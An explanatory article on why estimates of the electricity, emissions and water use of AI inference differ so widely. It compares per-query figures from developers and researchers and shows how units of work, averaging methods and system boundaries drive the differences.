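# Why estimates of AI inference energy and water use diverge so widely

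## The published figures and the terms needed to compare them

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to answer requests, whereas training produces the model. Inference happens mostly in data centres and uses electricity. Power plants emit greenhouse gases to supply that electricity, and both the power plants and the data centres' cooling equipment evaporate water. Since 2023, academics, companies and journalists have tried to work out how much electricity, emissions and water to attribute to one chatbot question, and their estimates differ widely. In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) found that those for a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours. This hundredfold spread remained after Bahi adjusted the estimates to count roughly the same equipment.

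A few figures recur in discussions of AI's energy and water use. The oldest, about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request, comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary in the energy journal *Joule*. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT grew, uses half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 answers. In 2025, *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the energy per request at about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the de Vries figure.

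Between June and August 2025, three developers published their own figures. OpenAI's appeared in *The Gentle Singularity*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The French company Mistral AI published its figures in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), and Google's appeared in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The newest figure covers a different kind of use. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of personal logs from a coding agent, a program that plans, writes and runs code on its own.

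| Source | Published | Unit of work | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries (historical) | October 2023 | one ChatGPT request | about 3 Wh | worked back from an analyst firm's estimate of ChatGPT's servers |
| Li and colleagues (historical) | 2023 | 10 to 50 medium-length GPT-3 answers | 500 mL of water | assumed energy times local water factors |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | one GPT-4o query | 0.3 Wh | modelled from chip and model specifications |
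| Altman | June 2025 | "average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh; 0.000085 gallons of water (0.3 mL) | company statement, no method given |
| Mistral AI | July 2025 | one 400-token answer | 1.14 g CO2e; 45 mL of water | life-cycle assessment |
| Elsworth and colleagues | August 2025 | median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh; 0.03 g CO2e; 0.26 mL of water | metered in Google's data centres |
| The Climate Brink | August 2026 | one prompt to a coding agent | about 150 Wh (60 to 290) | one user's logs times published energy factors |

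A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes, and the average American household uses more than 28,000 a day, according to Epoch AI. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills, is a thousand watt-hours. Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) is the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as the actual mix of gases.

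Taken at face value, the table's figures imply that a Mistral answer uses about 170 times as much water as a Google answer and causes nearly 40 times the emissions, and that a prompt to a coding agent uses about 600 times as much energy as a Gemini prompt. Several rows cannot be compared directly, because Mistral published no energy figure and Epoch AI estimated only energy. Altman gave his numbers in a parenthetical remark in a blog post about superintelligence.

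The figures also go out of date. The two historical rows describe the models and chips of the GPT-3 era, so they don't apply to a present-day chatbot. The 2025 rows are becoming outdated too. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the twelve months to May 2025.

### From a typed prompt to a power plant

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models process and produce. An OpenAI token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 400-token answer is about 300 words long. The tokens go to machines that hold the model, which consists of billions of numbers (parameters) set during training. The model first processes the whole input, a phase called prefill, and keeps the intermediate results in memory.

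After processing the prompt, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the model, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, and an answer of 500 tokens, which works out to about 100 trillion operations.

When the conversation continues, or when a coding agent takes its next step, the system can reuse the stored results for text the model has already processed. This reuse, called a cache read, takes less energy than processing the text again. Bahi points out that no provider discloses how much energy a cache read takes, so the size of the saving is unknown.

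Accelerators are the specialised chips that do most of a model's computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google also builds its own tensor processing units (TPUs). An Nvidia H100, the GPU in Epoch AI's estimate, is rated at 700 watts, and the ordinary processors and memory around it also draw power. A server handles many requests on the same chips at once, which is called batching, so the energy used is divided among those requests.

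Utilisation is the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work. Epoch AI put it at roughly 10% of an accelerator's peak arithmetic rate during inference, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Operators also maintain idle capacity, meaning machines that are serving no requests but stay powered on for traffic peaks and failures.

Nearly all of the servers' electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Li and colleagues describe this in two stages. First, air or a liquid coolant carries the heat away from the servers without evaporating water. Equipment for the whole building then releases the heat outdoors, often through a cooling tower, which cools by evaporating water. An operator can instead install dry coolers, which use no water on site but generally need more electricity.

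Engineers summarise the result in two ratios:

- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total data-centre electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Google's fleet averages 1.09, so every kilowatt-hour of computing brings with it another 0.09 for cooling, power conversion and the like.
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. Google's value is 1.15.

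Water withdrawal is all the water a data centre takes from a source, and water consumption is the part that does not return to that source, mostly because it evaporates. The 1.15 litres are water consumption, and Google consumes about 80% of what it withdraws.

Generating the electricity that a data centre buys also consumes water, because many power plants evaporate it. For this off-site water, Li and colleagues use an American average of about 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. To estimate greenhouse gas emissions, analysts multiply the electricity used by an emission factor, in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. A location-based factor is the average for the local grid, whatever the company has contracted to buy. A market-based factor credits the company for its purchases of clean energy. A marginal factor measures the emissions that one additional kilowatt-hour of demand causes.

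The embodied burden is the energy, water and emissions from making the chips and servers, building the data centre, and eventually disposing of them. Training the model adds a separate burden before anyone uses it.

### Life-cycle assessment

Industrial ecologists have a standard procedure for this kind of accounting, life-cycle assessment (LCA), which counts a product's environmental burdens from raw materials to disposal. The standards ISO 14040 and 14044 define it. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for applying LCA to AI models and go through its four stages. In the first, goal and scope, the analyst decides the study's purpose, its functional unit and its system boundary. The functional unit is the amount of service to which the burdens are assigned, such as one 400-token answer, and the system boundary specifies which processes are counted and which are left out.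 In the inventory stage, the analyst adds up physical flows inside that boundary, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity, litres of water and kilograms of metal. Impact assessment then converts these flows into effects such as warming or resource depletion. Mistral AI, for example, expresses its use of minerals as an equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce element. A kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, and a kilogram of copper counts as less than a millionth of a kilogram. In the last stage, interpretation, the analyst identifies the parts of the life cycle that dominate the total and tests how much the result would change if the data were wrong.

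Of the organisations in the table, only Mistral AI declares compliance with the ISO standards. The others mostly estimated or metered electricity and did little or nothing more, which is reasonable but tends to leave the first stage incomplete. The OpenAI and Google energy figures look similar, at 0.34 and 0.24 Wh, but OpenAI's describes an "average" query and Google's a median prompt. Fernandez and colleagues warn that the two are hard to compare without knowing what work the models were doing. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for corporate reporting, uses kilograms of CO2e per million tokens rather than per query.

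An LCA can also be attributional or consequential, and people often quote one kind to answer a question that calls for the other. In the usual distinction, given by López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, an attributional assessment assigns a share of existing burdens to a product, while a consequential assessment estimates how total burdens change because of a decision. Google's figure is attributional, because the company metered the machines that serve Gemini, including idle ones, and divided by the number of prompts. Someone who wonders what they would save by not sending a prompt needs a consequential estimate. Google's average is at best a rough guide to that, since the idle machines would stay on regardless. The difference is clearest for training. An attributional study may well assign each answer a share of the energy used to train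 the model, but one more query adds nothing to that energy because, as Epoch AI notes, a model doesn't wear out with use.

### The chain of multiplication

Nearly every per-query figure comes from some or all of the same calculation:

*footprint = work done × energy per unit of work × overheads × emission or water factor + a share of fixed burdens*

The work done might be 500 tokens of output, or everything an agent reads and writes in an afternoon. Energy per unit of work depends on the model, the chip and the batching. Overheads cover the electricity that the first two terms leave out, which goes to host processors, idle capacity and cooling. These three terms give the total in watt-hours. The next factor converts that electricity into grams of emissions or litres of water, though water strictly needs two factors, one for the site and one for the grid. The fixed burdens are those that don't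 grow with each query, chiefly hardware manufacture and training. Dividing them among the services that share them requires a rule, which LCA practitioners call allocation.

Google's emissions figure illustrates the last two steps. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied 0.24 Wh by a market-based factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives 0.023 grams. They then added 0.010 grams, mostly for manufacturing the hardware, and rounded the total to 0.03. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a later Epoch AI overview, similarly adds a fixed burden to an energy figure. Its estimate is about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model.

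Because the main terms are multiplied together, modest disagreements compound quickly. Suppose two analysts study the same model and agree that its chips use 1 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, but differ by a factor of two on each of three other terms.

| Step | Analyst A | Analyst B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | 2 |
| Energy at the chip | 0.25 Wh | 0.5 Wh | 2 |
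| Multiplier for overheads | 1 (chips only) | 2 | 2 |
| Total electricity | 0.25 Wh | 1 Wh | 4 |
| Emission factor | 200 g per kWh | 400 g per kWh | 2 |
| Emissions per answer | 0.05 g | 0.4 g | 8 |

Neither analyst's assumptions are extreme. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens, which it called somewhat pessimistic, while one dataset of chatbot conversations averaged 261. Elsworth and colleagues mention that *MIT Technology Review* doubled measured GPU energy to account for everything else, while several benchmarks count only the GPU. Emissions per unit of electricity can easily differ twofold between grids. A fourth twofold difference, such as in energy per token, would widen the gap from eightfold to sixteenfold.

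Totals can also match when their assumptions differ. If analyst B had assumed the longer answer but counted only the chips, and analyst A had assumed the shorter answer but included the doubled overheads, both would have reported 0.5 Wh. Matching totals are therefore weaker evidence than they look until someone has compared the terms behind them.

Fixed burdens behave differently because they are added rather than multiplied. If Google's emission factor halved, the electricity part of its figure would fall from 0.023 to about 0.011 grams, but the 0.010 grams from hardware would not change, so the total would fall by only about a third.

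Harmonisation means adjusting published figures to a common boundary before comparing them. An analyst who knows which terms a figure includes can often add the missing ones. Bahi did this by scaling up the estimates that counted only accelerators or only servers. Bahi flagged Altman's 0.34 Wh but did not adjust it, because OpenAI has never said what the number covers.

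## Choosing the unit of work: a prompt, a token or a finished task

Every result of a life-cycle assessment is an amount per functional unit, so the analyst has to choose that unit before collecting data. ISO 14040, reproduced as the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2023), defines the functional unit as the "quantified performance of a product system for use as a reference unit". The analyst therefore specifies the service, then works out how much equipment, electricity and material that service requires.

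Transport is the usual classroom example. To compare a car with a bus, the Université de technologie de Compiègne, in *Functional unit and reference flow*, suggests "moving one person over 10km", possibly with conditions on comfort. "One trip" is too vague, because a trip could be one kilometre or a thousand. The conditions matter because an LCA studies the substitution of one product for another, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Product, Functional Unit and Reference Flows in LCA*. The functional unit therefore has to include the properties without which the customer would refuse to switch.

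"One query" has no fixed length or standard of quality. It could be a request for a joke or a question about a hundred-page contract, and a wrong answer counts the same as a right one. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) criticizes the Google and OpenAI figures for omitting most of what a reader would need: the number of input and output tokens, which model was used, and whether the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation are counted. Mistral AI's unit, a 400-token answer, is better because it fixes the answer's length, but it still doesn't account for whether the answer was any good.

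In Google's paper, Elsworth and colleagues use the term "functional unit" for one serving AI computer, meaning a host machine with its attached trays of accelerators. An LCA practitioner would class that computer as equipment used to provide the service, not as the functional unit. The wording doesn't affect Google's arithmetic, because it only identifies the machines that the company metered, and the results are per prompt. But it could give the impression that Google specified the service, when the paper doesn't even give a token count for its median prompt.

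A stricter unit is possible. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, use one generated token, but they count it only if the answer scores above a quality threshold, starts within a second and then continues at a reading pace. They also state how many requests per second the machine is handling. The calculation is then:

*emissions per functional unit = total emissions ÷ number of tokens that meet the quality and speed limits*

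When emissions are divided by the number of useful tokens, a bad answer adds to the emissions but not to the token count. Suppose a small model emits 1 unit per token and 30% of its tokens are useful, while a large model emits 2 units per token and 90% are useful. The small model then emits 3.3 units per useful token and the large model emits 2.2.

Wu and colleagues found this reversal in practice. They had three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 summarise news articles on an H100, and scored the summaries with another model trained to predict human preferences. The smallest model had the lowest emissions per qualifying token when the quality threshold was lax, but emitted over 1.8 times as much as the largest when it was strictest. At higher traffic the largest model became too slow to qualify, and the ranking changed again. These were single runs of small models that are now dated, so I wouldn't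 apply the numbers to a current chatbot, but the same reversal occurs whenever a small model fails often enough.

### What one prompt to a coding agent sets off

The choice of unit matters most for agents, where a single typed prompt starts a long series of model calls. Couch describes this process for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program sends the user's message to the model together with standing instructions and tool descriptions, which came to almost 20,000 tokens in Couch's case. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program runs the tool on the user's computer and sends the result back with the whole conversation so far. This repeats until the model needs no more tool results.

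*FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, points out that token use grows with both the number of calls and the length of the conversation, because each call includes all the text accumulated so far. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text but not the number of tokens processed. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step has a context of 218,000 tokens by its hundredth call. By then it has processed nearly 12 million tokens in total, almost all of them repeats.

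Hausfather's study in The Climate Brink covers one heavy user, Hausfather, who typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code between 31 May and 25 July 2026. The prompts led to just over 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. That is roughly 2.9 million tokens per prompt, compared with about a thousand for an ordinary chat exchange. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads, about 0.4% were text and code the model wrote, and the rest were new input.

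These token counts are good data, since the logs record what Anthropic's servers reported for every call. But the logs repeat the usage record for each part of a response, so adding up the lines gives a total about 2.2 times too high.

The energy figure is much less certain, because Anthropic publishes no energy use per token. Hausfather tried three sets of conversion factors:

- *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, plus 10% for the data centre's overhead. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* derives these from Google's 0.24 Wh by assuming a prompt of roughly 500 tokens and a threefold difference between output and input.
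- Couch's factors combine Epoch AI's model of ChatGPT with Anthropic's price list.
- A tool called claude-carbon infers energy from prices, at about 2 joules per token for Anthropic's large Opus models and 0.3 joules for the small Haiku ones.

The results ranged from about 70 to 330 kWh for the eight weeks. The best estimate was 170 kWh, an average of about 150 Wh for each of the 1,138 prompts.

The agreement among the three methods is weak evidence that their shared range is right. None of them measures Anthropic's machines, and all three assume that a cache read uses about 10% as much energy as fresh input because Anthropic charges 10% of the price for it. Hausfather varied this share from 1% to 25%. Applying the first set of factors to the published token mix gives about 65 kWh at 1% and 325 kWh at 25%, which is nearly the whole published range. The range therefore mostly reflects uncertainty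 about the energy of cache reads, and the true figure could lie outside it if the factors for fresh input and output are also wrong.

### Why Couch's session used a fifteenth of the energy

Couch had made a similar estimate in January 2026, of 41 Wh for the median session. Couch typed five of that session's 24 requests, and the program sent the other 19 with tool results. Hausfather puts the median session at about 600 Wh, nearly fifteen times as much.

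Most of the gap comes from the amount of work in each session. Couch's session processed 592,439 tokens, while Hausfather's processed around ten million over more than a hundred calls, including calls by helper agents that the main agent started for large data analyses. Per million tokens, the two estimates are close, at 69 Wh for Couch and 60 Wh for Hausfather.

The amount of work in a session also varies. One developer may open a new session for every small job, while another may keep the same one going all afternoon. Couch's median working day came to 1,300 Wh and Hausfather's average day to 3,000 Wh, so their daily figures differ by a little over a factor of two. Bahi needed one reference value for a session and used 321 Wh, the midpoint of 41 and 600 Wh, which doesn't describe either person's work.

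Two enthusiasts' logs are weak evidence about other users. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, though they measured tokens, not energy. They ran eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, four times each on 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model they broke down by token type, cache reads were the largest category at every stage of the work. Hausfather's token counts are therefore not just a result of his own habits. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* also estimates that long reasoning and agentic queries use more than ten times the energy of ordinary ones.

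Bai and colleagues' results also suggest that "one coding task" is a poor unit. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. When the same model repeated the same problem, its longest run typically used twice as many tokens as its shortest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Experts' difficulty ratings were poor predictors of token use. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

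### From tokens to watt-hours

Couch's factors make it easy to see how the type of token affects the result. For a million tokens, Couch reckons on 1,950 Wh if they are output, 390 Wh if they are fresh input and 39 Wh if they come from the cache. To get them, Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with about 100,000 input tokens and 530 output tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, so Couch assumed that output also takes five times the energy:

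*input factor = 40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens ≈ 390 Wh per million*

The table applies these factors to three kinds of request. The agent prompt uses Hausfather's total of 2.9 million tokens and his proportions, with all new material treated as fresh input.

| | Short chat answer | Reasoning answer | Agent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input tokens | 100 | 100 | 104,400 |
| Cache reads | 0 | 0 | 2,784,000 |
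| Output tokens | 500 | 5,000 | 11,600 |
| Energy for fresh input | 0.04 Wh | 0.04 Wh | 41 Wh |
| Energy for cache reads | 0 | 0 | 109 Wh |
| Energy for output | 0.98 Wh | 9.75 Wh | 23 Wh |
| Total | 1.0 Wh | 9.8 Wh | 172 Wh |

Output accounts for nearly all the energy of the two chat answers. In the agent prompt it accounts for only 13%, while cache reads account for 63%, even though each token read from the cache uses one-fiftieth as much energy as an output token. The agent's total therefore depends heavily on the energy assumed for cache reads. The agent prompt would use 74 Wh if that were set at 1% of the fresh-input factor and 335 Wh at 25%, while the totals for the two chat answers wouldn't change.

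Ignoring token types altogether causes a larger error. Multiplying all 2.9 million tokens by the fresh-input factor gives over 1,100 Wh, while counting only the output, as is common for chat, gives 23 Wh, even though both figures could be described as energy per token times the number of tokens.

The first column gives 1.0 Wh for a short answer, but Epoch AI estimates 0.3 Wh for the same kind of answer, even though Couch's factors come from Epoch AI's work. The figures differ because Couch deliberately took the factors from the 100,000-token query. A model processes the whole preceding text for each new token, so a token at the end of a long conversation takes more energy than one near the start. For short queries, Couch calculates about 540 Wh per million output tokens and 110 Wh per million input tokens. With those factors, the short answer uses 0.28 Wh and the reasoning answer 2.7 Wh.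 The agent prompt then uses about 600 times as much energy as the short answer, compared with about 170 times in the table.

A per-token factor is accurate only for roughly the context length it came from. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* acknowledges that constant factors will tend to undercount long-context and agentic work. Its own factors come from ordinary Gemini prompts, so Hausfather's central estimate may be too low.

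Prices are also an unreliable basis, as Couch admits, because they reflect business strategy as well as cost. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's ChatGPT estimate, suggested a rough check against Anthropic's total power use for inference. Couch's typical day came to about 1,300 Wh and $17.50 worth of tokens, or 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, annual revenue of about $10 billion would imply some 85 megawatts, and You put the actual figure above 80 megawatts. The comparison assumes that other customers use the same energy per dollar as Couch. If they do, Couch's estimate is unlikely to be much too high, though it could be too low.

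### The median and the mean

Even with a well-defined unit, analysts have to choose a value, such as the mean or the median, to represent all requests. A few requests use far more energy than the rest, so the mean can be much higher than the median.

Google's published figure is an unusual median because it is based on the average energy per prompt of each model, not the energy of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculate this average for every model that serves the Gemini app. They rank the models from lowest to highest average and count prompts in that order until they reach the 50th percentile. The day's figure is the average for the model that served that prompt. They rejected the overall mean because small groups of prompts, either very long or served by poorly utilised models, use a disproportionate share of the energy and make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user.

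In a hypothetical example, a light model serves 900 of a day's 1,000 prompts, a reasoning model serves 90 and a heavy research model serves 10.

| Prompts | Number | Energy per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light model, short | 800 | 0.12 Wh | 96 Wh |
| Light model, long | 100 | 1.2 Wh | 120 Wh |
| Reasoning model | 90 | 4 Wh | 360 Wh |
| Research model | 10 | 100 Wh | 1,000 Wh |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,576 Wh |

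The light model uses 216 Wh for 900 prompts, an average of 0.24 Wh each. Google's method reports that average because the light model serves the 50th-percentile prompt. The true median prompt uses half as much, 0.12 Wh. The mean is 1.6 Wh, more than six times the result of Google's method, because ten prompts use 63% of the energy. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 1,000 prompts would miss about 85% of the day's electricity.

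The median also responds oddly to change. If the ten research prompts used twice as much energy, the mean would rise to 2.6 Wh, but the published median would stay at 0.24 Wh. If the light model's share of prompts fell below half, the median would jump to 4 Wh. Google's choice of the median is still sensible, because Elsworth and colleagues set out to estimate how much energy a typical prompt uses. Calculating the total requires the mean, which Google has not published.

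The same problem affects the best-known comparison in this area, Hausfather's finding that an agent prompt uses 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. The agent figure, 150 Wh, is a mean (170 kWh divided by 1,138 prompts), while the chat figure, 0.24 Wh, is Google's kind of median for Gemini. Hausfather's use was very uneven, with a heaviest day of 11 kWh against an average of 3 kWh, so the median agent prompt was probably well below 150 Wh. Gemini's mean would be above 0.24 Wh. Comparing two medians or two means would therefore give a smaller ratio. If Gemini's prompts were distributed as in the invented example, the ratio of means would be about 95. That is still large enough to support the broader point about agents, but I would not quote 600 as a measured constant.

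Fast Company Middle East added to the confusion by reporting that Hausfather's median prompt used around 150 kilowatt-hours. The article named the wrong type of average and overstated the figure a thousandfold by using kilowatt-hours instead of watt-hours. At that rate, two prompts would have used more electricity than Hausfather's best estimate for all eight weeks.

### Matching the unit to the question

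Energy per prompt can help someone judge whether their casual chatbot use matters, if their prompts resemble the ones the figure is based on. It can also track one service over time if the mix of requests stays much the same. It is a bad unit for comparing providers and means very little for agents. Hausfather likens counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips.

Energy per token is more practical for a company with usage logs, and proposed reporting standards favour it for that reason. It tracks the machines' work more closely than a prompt count does, as long as the log separates fresh input, cache reads and output. But tokens differ between models, because each model family has its own tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. If two models each use 0.3 Wh to write the same paragraph, and one tokeniser splits it into 400 tokens and the other into 500, the results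 are 0.75 and 0.6 Wh per thousand tokens. The second model looks 20% more efficient, although both used the same amount of energy. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* expects this error to be smaller than others in its framework, such as the error in the share of training emissions.

Long-windedness is a more serious problem, because a model that pads its answers can use little energy per token but a lot per useful answer. Cutting tokens doesn't reliably help. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one engineer's token spending, cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the text that tools returned to a coding agent. The bill rose 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. That figure is for money, not energy, but extra turns also use electricity.

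Energy per completed task comes closest to what LCA asks for, since the completed task is what the user wanted. It brings in retries and failures, which the other units leave out. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the user keeps trying until one does, then:

*energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p) ÷ p*

According to *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), an earlier study called SWE-Effi found that unresolved coding attempts use about four times the resources of successful ones. If a successful attempt used 100 Wh and a failed one 400 Wh, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would use 200 Wh per completed task, counting failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time would use 500 Wh, even though each successful attempt uses the same energy for both agents.

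Some of that fourfold difference presumably arises because agents fail more often on hard problems, which take more tokens anyway. The difference also varies by model. Bai and colleagues compared 100 problems that all eight models failed with 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the failures, while Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, used about two million. Across repeated runs of the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the one that used the next fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used more tokens, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

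A finished task is hard to use as a unit because someone has to decide when the task is complete. Benchmarks have test suites for that, but most office work doesn't, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* rejects a per-task unit for now because nobody has an auditable measure of output quality. Tasks also vary so much in size that an average across all of them would mean little. The unit works best for a narrow choice, such as which of two agents should fix a given set of bugs, where it can reveal differences that have nothing to do with the model. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a comparison in which the same software feature, built with the same model and held to the same review standard, varied about 2.5-fold in cost depending on the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools.

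## Drawing the system boundary: which equipment and life stages are counted

After choosing the unit of work, the analyst draws the system boundary. An energy figure for a chatbot answer can cover only the chip, or it can also cover the rest of the server, the spare machines and the cooling. An emissions figure can also include manufacturing the chip and running the experiments that preceded the model.

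ISO 14044 (ISO, 2006) sets rules for what an LCA may leave out. An analyst may omit a life stage, process or input only if the omission "does not significantly change the overall conclusions of the study", and must state each omission and explain its reasons and implications. Missing data does not by itself justify an omission. The analyst can fill the gap with a value from similar technology, or even with a zero, but must explain the value used.

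Analysts set cut-off criteria, thresholds below which they stop tracing minor inputs. They typically include enough inputs to cover a given percentage of the product's mass. The percentage is cumulative, so they can't drop thirty inputs of 1% each just because each is small. ISO leaves the percentage to the analyst but warns that mass alone can miss important inputs, and recommends thresholds for energy and environmental significance as well. For example, a mass threshold could easily exclude the gold in a circuit board, even though, by the factors in Mistral AI's assessment, one gram of gold depletes mineral resources as much as nearly 15 tonnes of copper. Inaba (2026) notes in *Cut-off criteria* that outright exclusions are becoming less necessary because LCA databases now offer proxy data.

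The rules are stricter for public claims that one product is better than another. Both assessments must use the same functional unit and equivalent boundaries, and interested parties must review the comparison. Anyone who uses Google's and Mistral AI's per-prompt figures to claim that one product is better is ignoring most of these requirements, although the rules bind only people who claim to follow the standard.

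### Inside the data centre

Bahi recorded which layers of equipment each published estimate includes. The table shows how many of the 132 estimates with an energy value include each layer, and how much energy that layer accounts for in Google's median Gemini prompt of May 2025.

| Layer | Estimates that count it | Energy in Google's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 127 | 0.14 Wh (58%) |
| Host processors and memory | 112 | 0.06 Wh (25%) |
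| Idle capacity | 1 in full, 17 partly or approximately | 0.02 Wh (10%) |
| Cooling and power conversion | 94, plus 11 approximately | 0.02 Wh (8%) |
| Hardware manufacture | 0 | outside the energy figure |
| Total | | 0.24 Wh |

One modelling study supplied 91 of the 134 rows in Bahi's database, so the counts reflect that study's methods as much as the field's. Still, it makes sense that few rows include idle capacity, since only the operator knows how many machines are waiting for work.

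To measure energy use, Elsworth and colleagues first listed every model that serves the Gemini app, including the supporting models that route prompts and score or classify text, which a benchmark of the main model would miss. They then identified the machines assigned to those models and metered them at their power supply units, which feed whole trays of equipment. This is a compromise between two kinds of meter that Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) describe in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*. Sensors on a chip give a detailed breakdown but can miss other loads, while a building's main meter captures all the power used but doesn't show which machine used it.

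For each machine and hour, Google records the average power of the whole machine (*P*), the time for which a model had the machine (*t*), the idle part of that time, and the power the machine draws when idle. The calculation then runs as follows, with each sum taken over all machines and hours:

- *total energy = sum of P × t × PUE*
- *overhead energy = sum of P × t × (PUE − 1)*
- *idle energy = sum of idle power × idle time*
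- *active energy = total − overhead − idle*

Elsworth and colleagues split the active energy between the accelerators and the host in proportion to the power each draws. They then divide each component of the energy by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

Suppose a machine averages 5 kW over ten hours, including two idle hours at 2.5 kW, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.09. The total is 54.5 kWh, of which 4.5 is overhead, 5 is idle energy and 45 is active energy. The overhead includes cooling the machine while it is idle, so switching it off for those two hours would save slightly more than 5 kWh.

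The reported size of these layers varies considerably. In Google's fleet, the host takes about 30% of a working machine's power, whereas *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 10–20% of server power as typical. For *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) ran the open model BLOOM on a rented cloud machine for 18 days. Memory took 23% of the electricity and the ordinary processors 2%, a combined share between the other two estimates. Analysts also disagree about what AI Energy Score, a public ranking of models, includes. Elsworth and colleagues list it as counting only the accelerators, while *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* lists it as covering host processors too.

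Idle energy varies most. BLOOM's cloud machine used 914 kWh to answer about 231,000 requests, or 4 Wh each, and roughly three-quarters of that energy kept the model loaded in memory. An analyst who counted only the extra power drawn while answering would have reported about 1 Wh per request. BLOOM was an extreme case because it handled about 560 requests an hour and did not batch them. Google moves its models between machines as demand changes, which helps explain why idle capacity accounts for only a tenth of its total energy use.

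Cooling and power conversion add modestly to electricity use in modern data centres. The PUE values in Bahi's sources range from Google's 1.09 to an assumed 1.27 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so they account for 8% to 21% of a data centre's electricity.

### The narrow figure of 0.10 Wh

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrow figure for the same service, to imitate the benchmarks in earlier studies. It came to 0.10 Wh, and they present the 2.4-fold gap between that and 0.24 Wh as a reason to standardise how companies measure.

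Only part of that gap comes from the boundary. The narrow figure counts just the active accelerators, but it also uses data from only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Across the whole fleet, the accelerators use 0.14 Wh. The gap therefore has two factors:

*0.24 ÷ 0.10 = (0.14 ÷ 0.10) × (0.24 ÷ 0.14) ≈ 1.4 × 1.72*

The factor of 1.4 comes from sampling efficient sites, and the factor of 1.72 from counting more equipment. (Google gets 1.72 from the accelerators' 58% share; the rounded figures give 1.71.) The components at the efficient sites confirm this split, since they total 0.17 Wh (0.10, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01), again about 1.7 times the accelerators alone. Converting a chip-only benchmark to Google's boundary therefore means multiplying by 1.72, not 2.4. The result will probably be too low if the benchmark kept its chips unusually busy.

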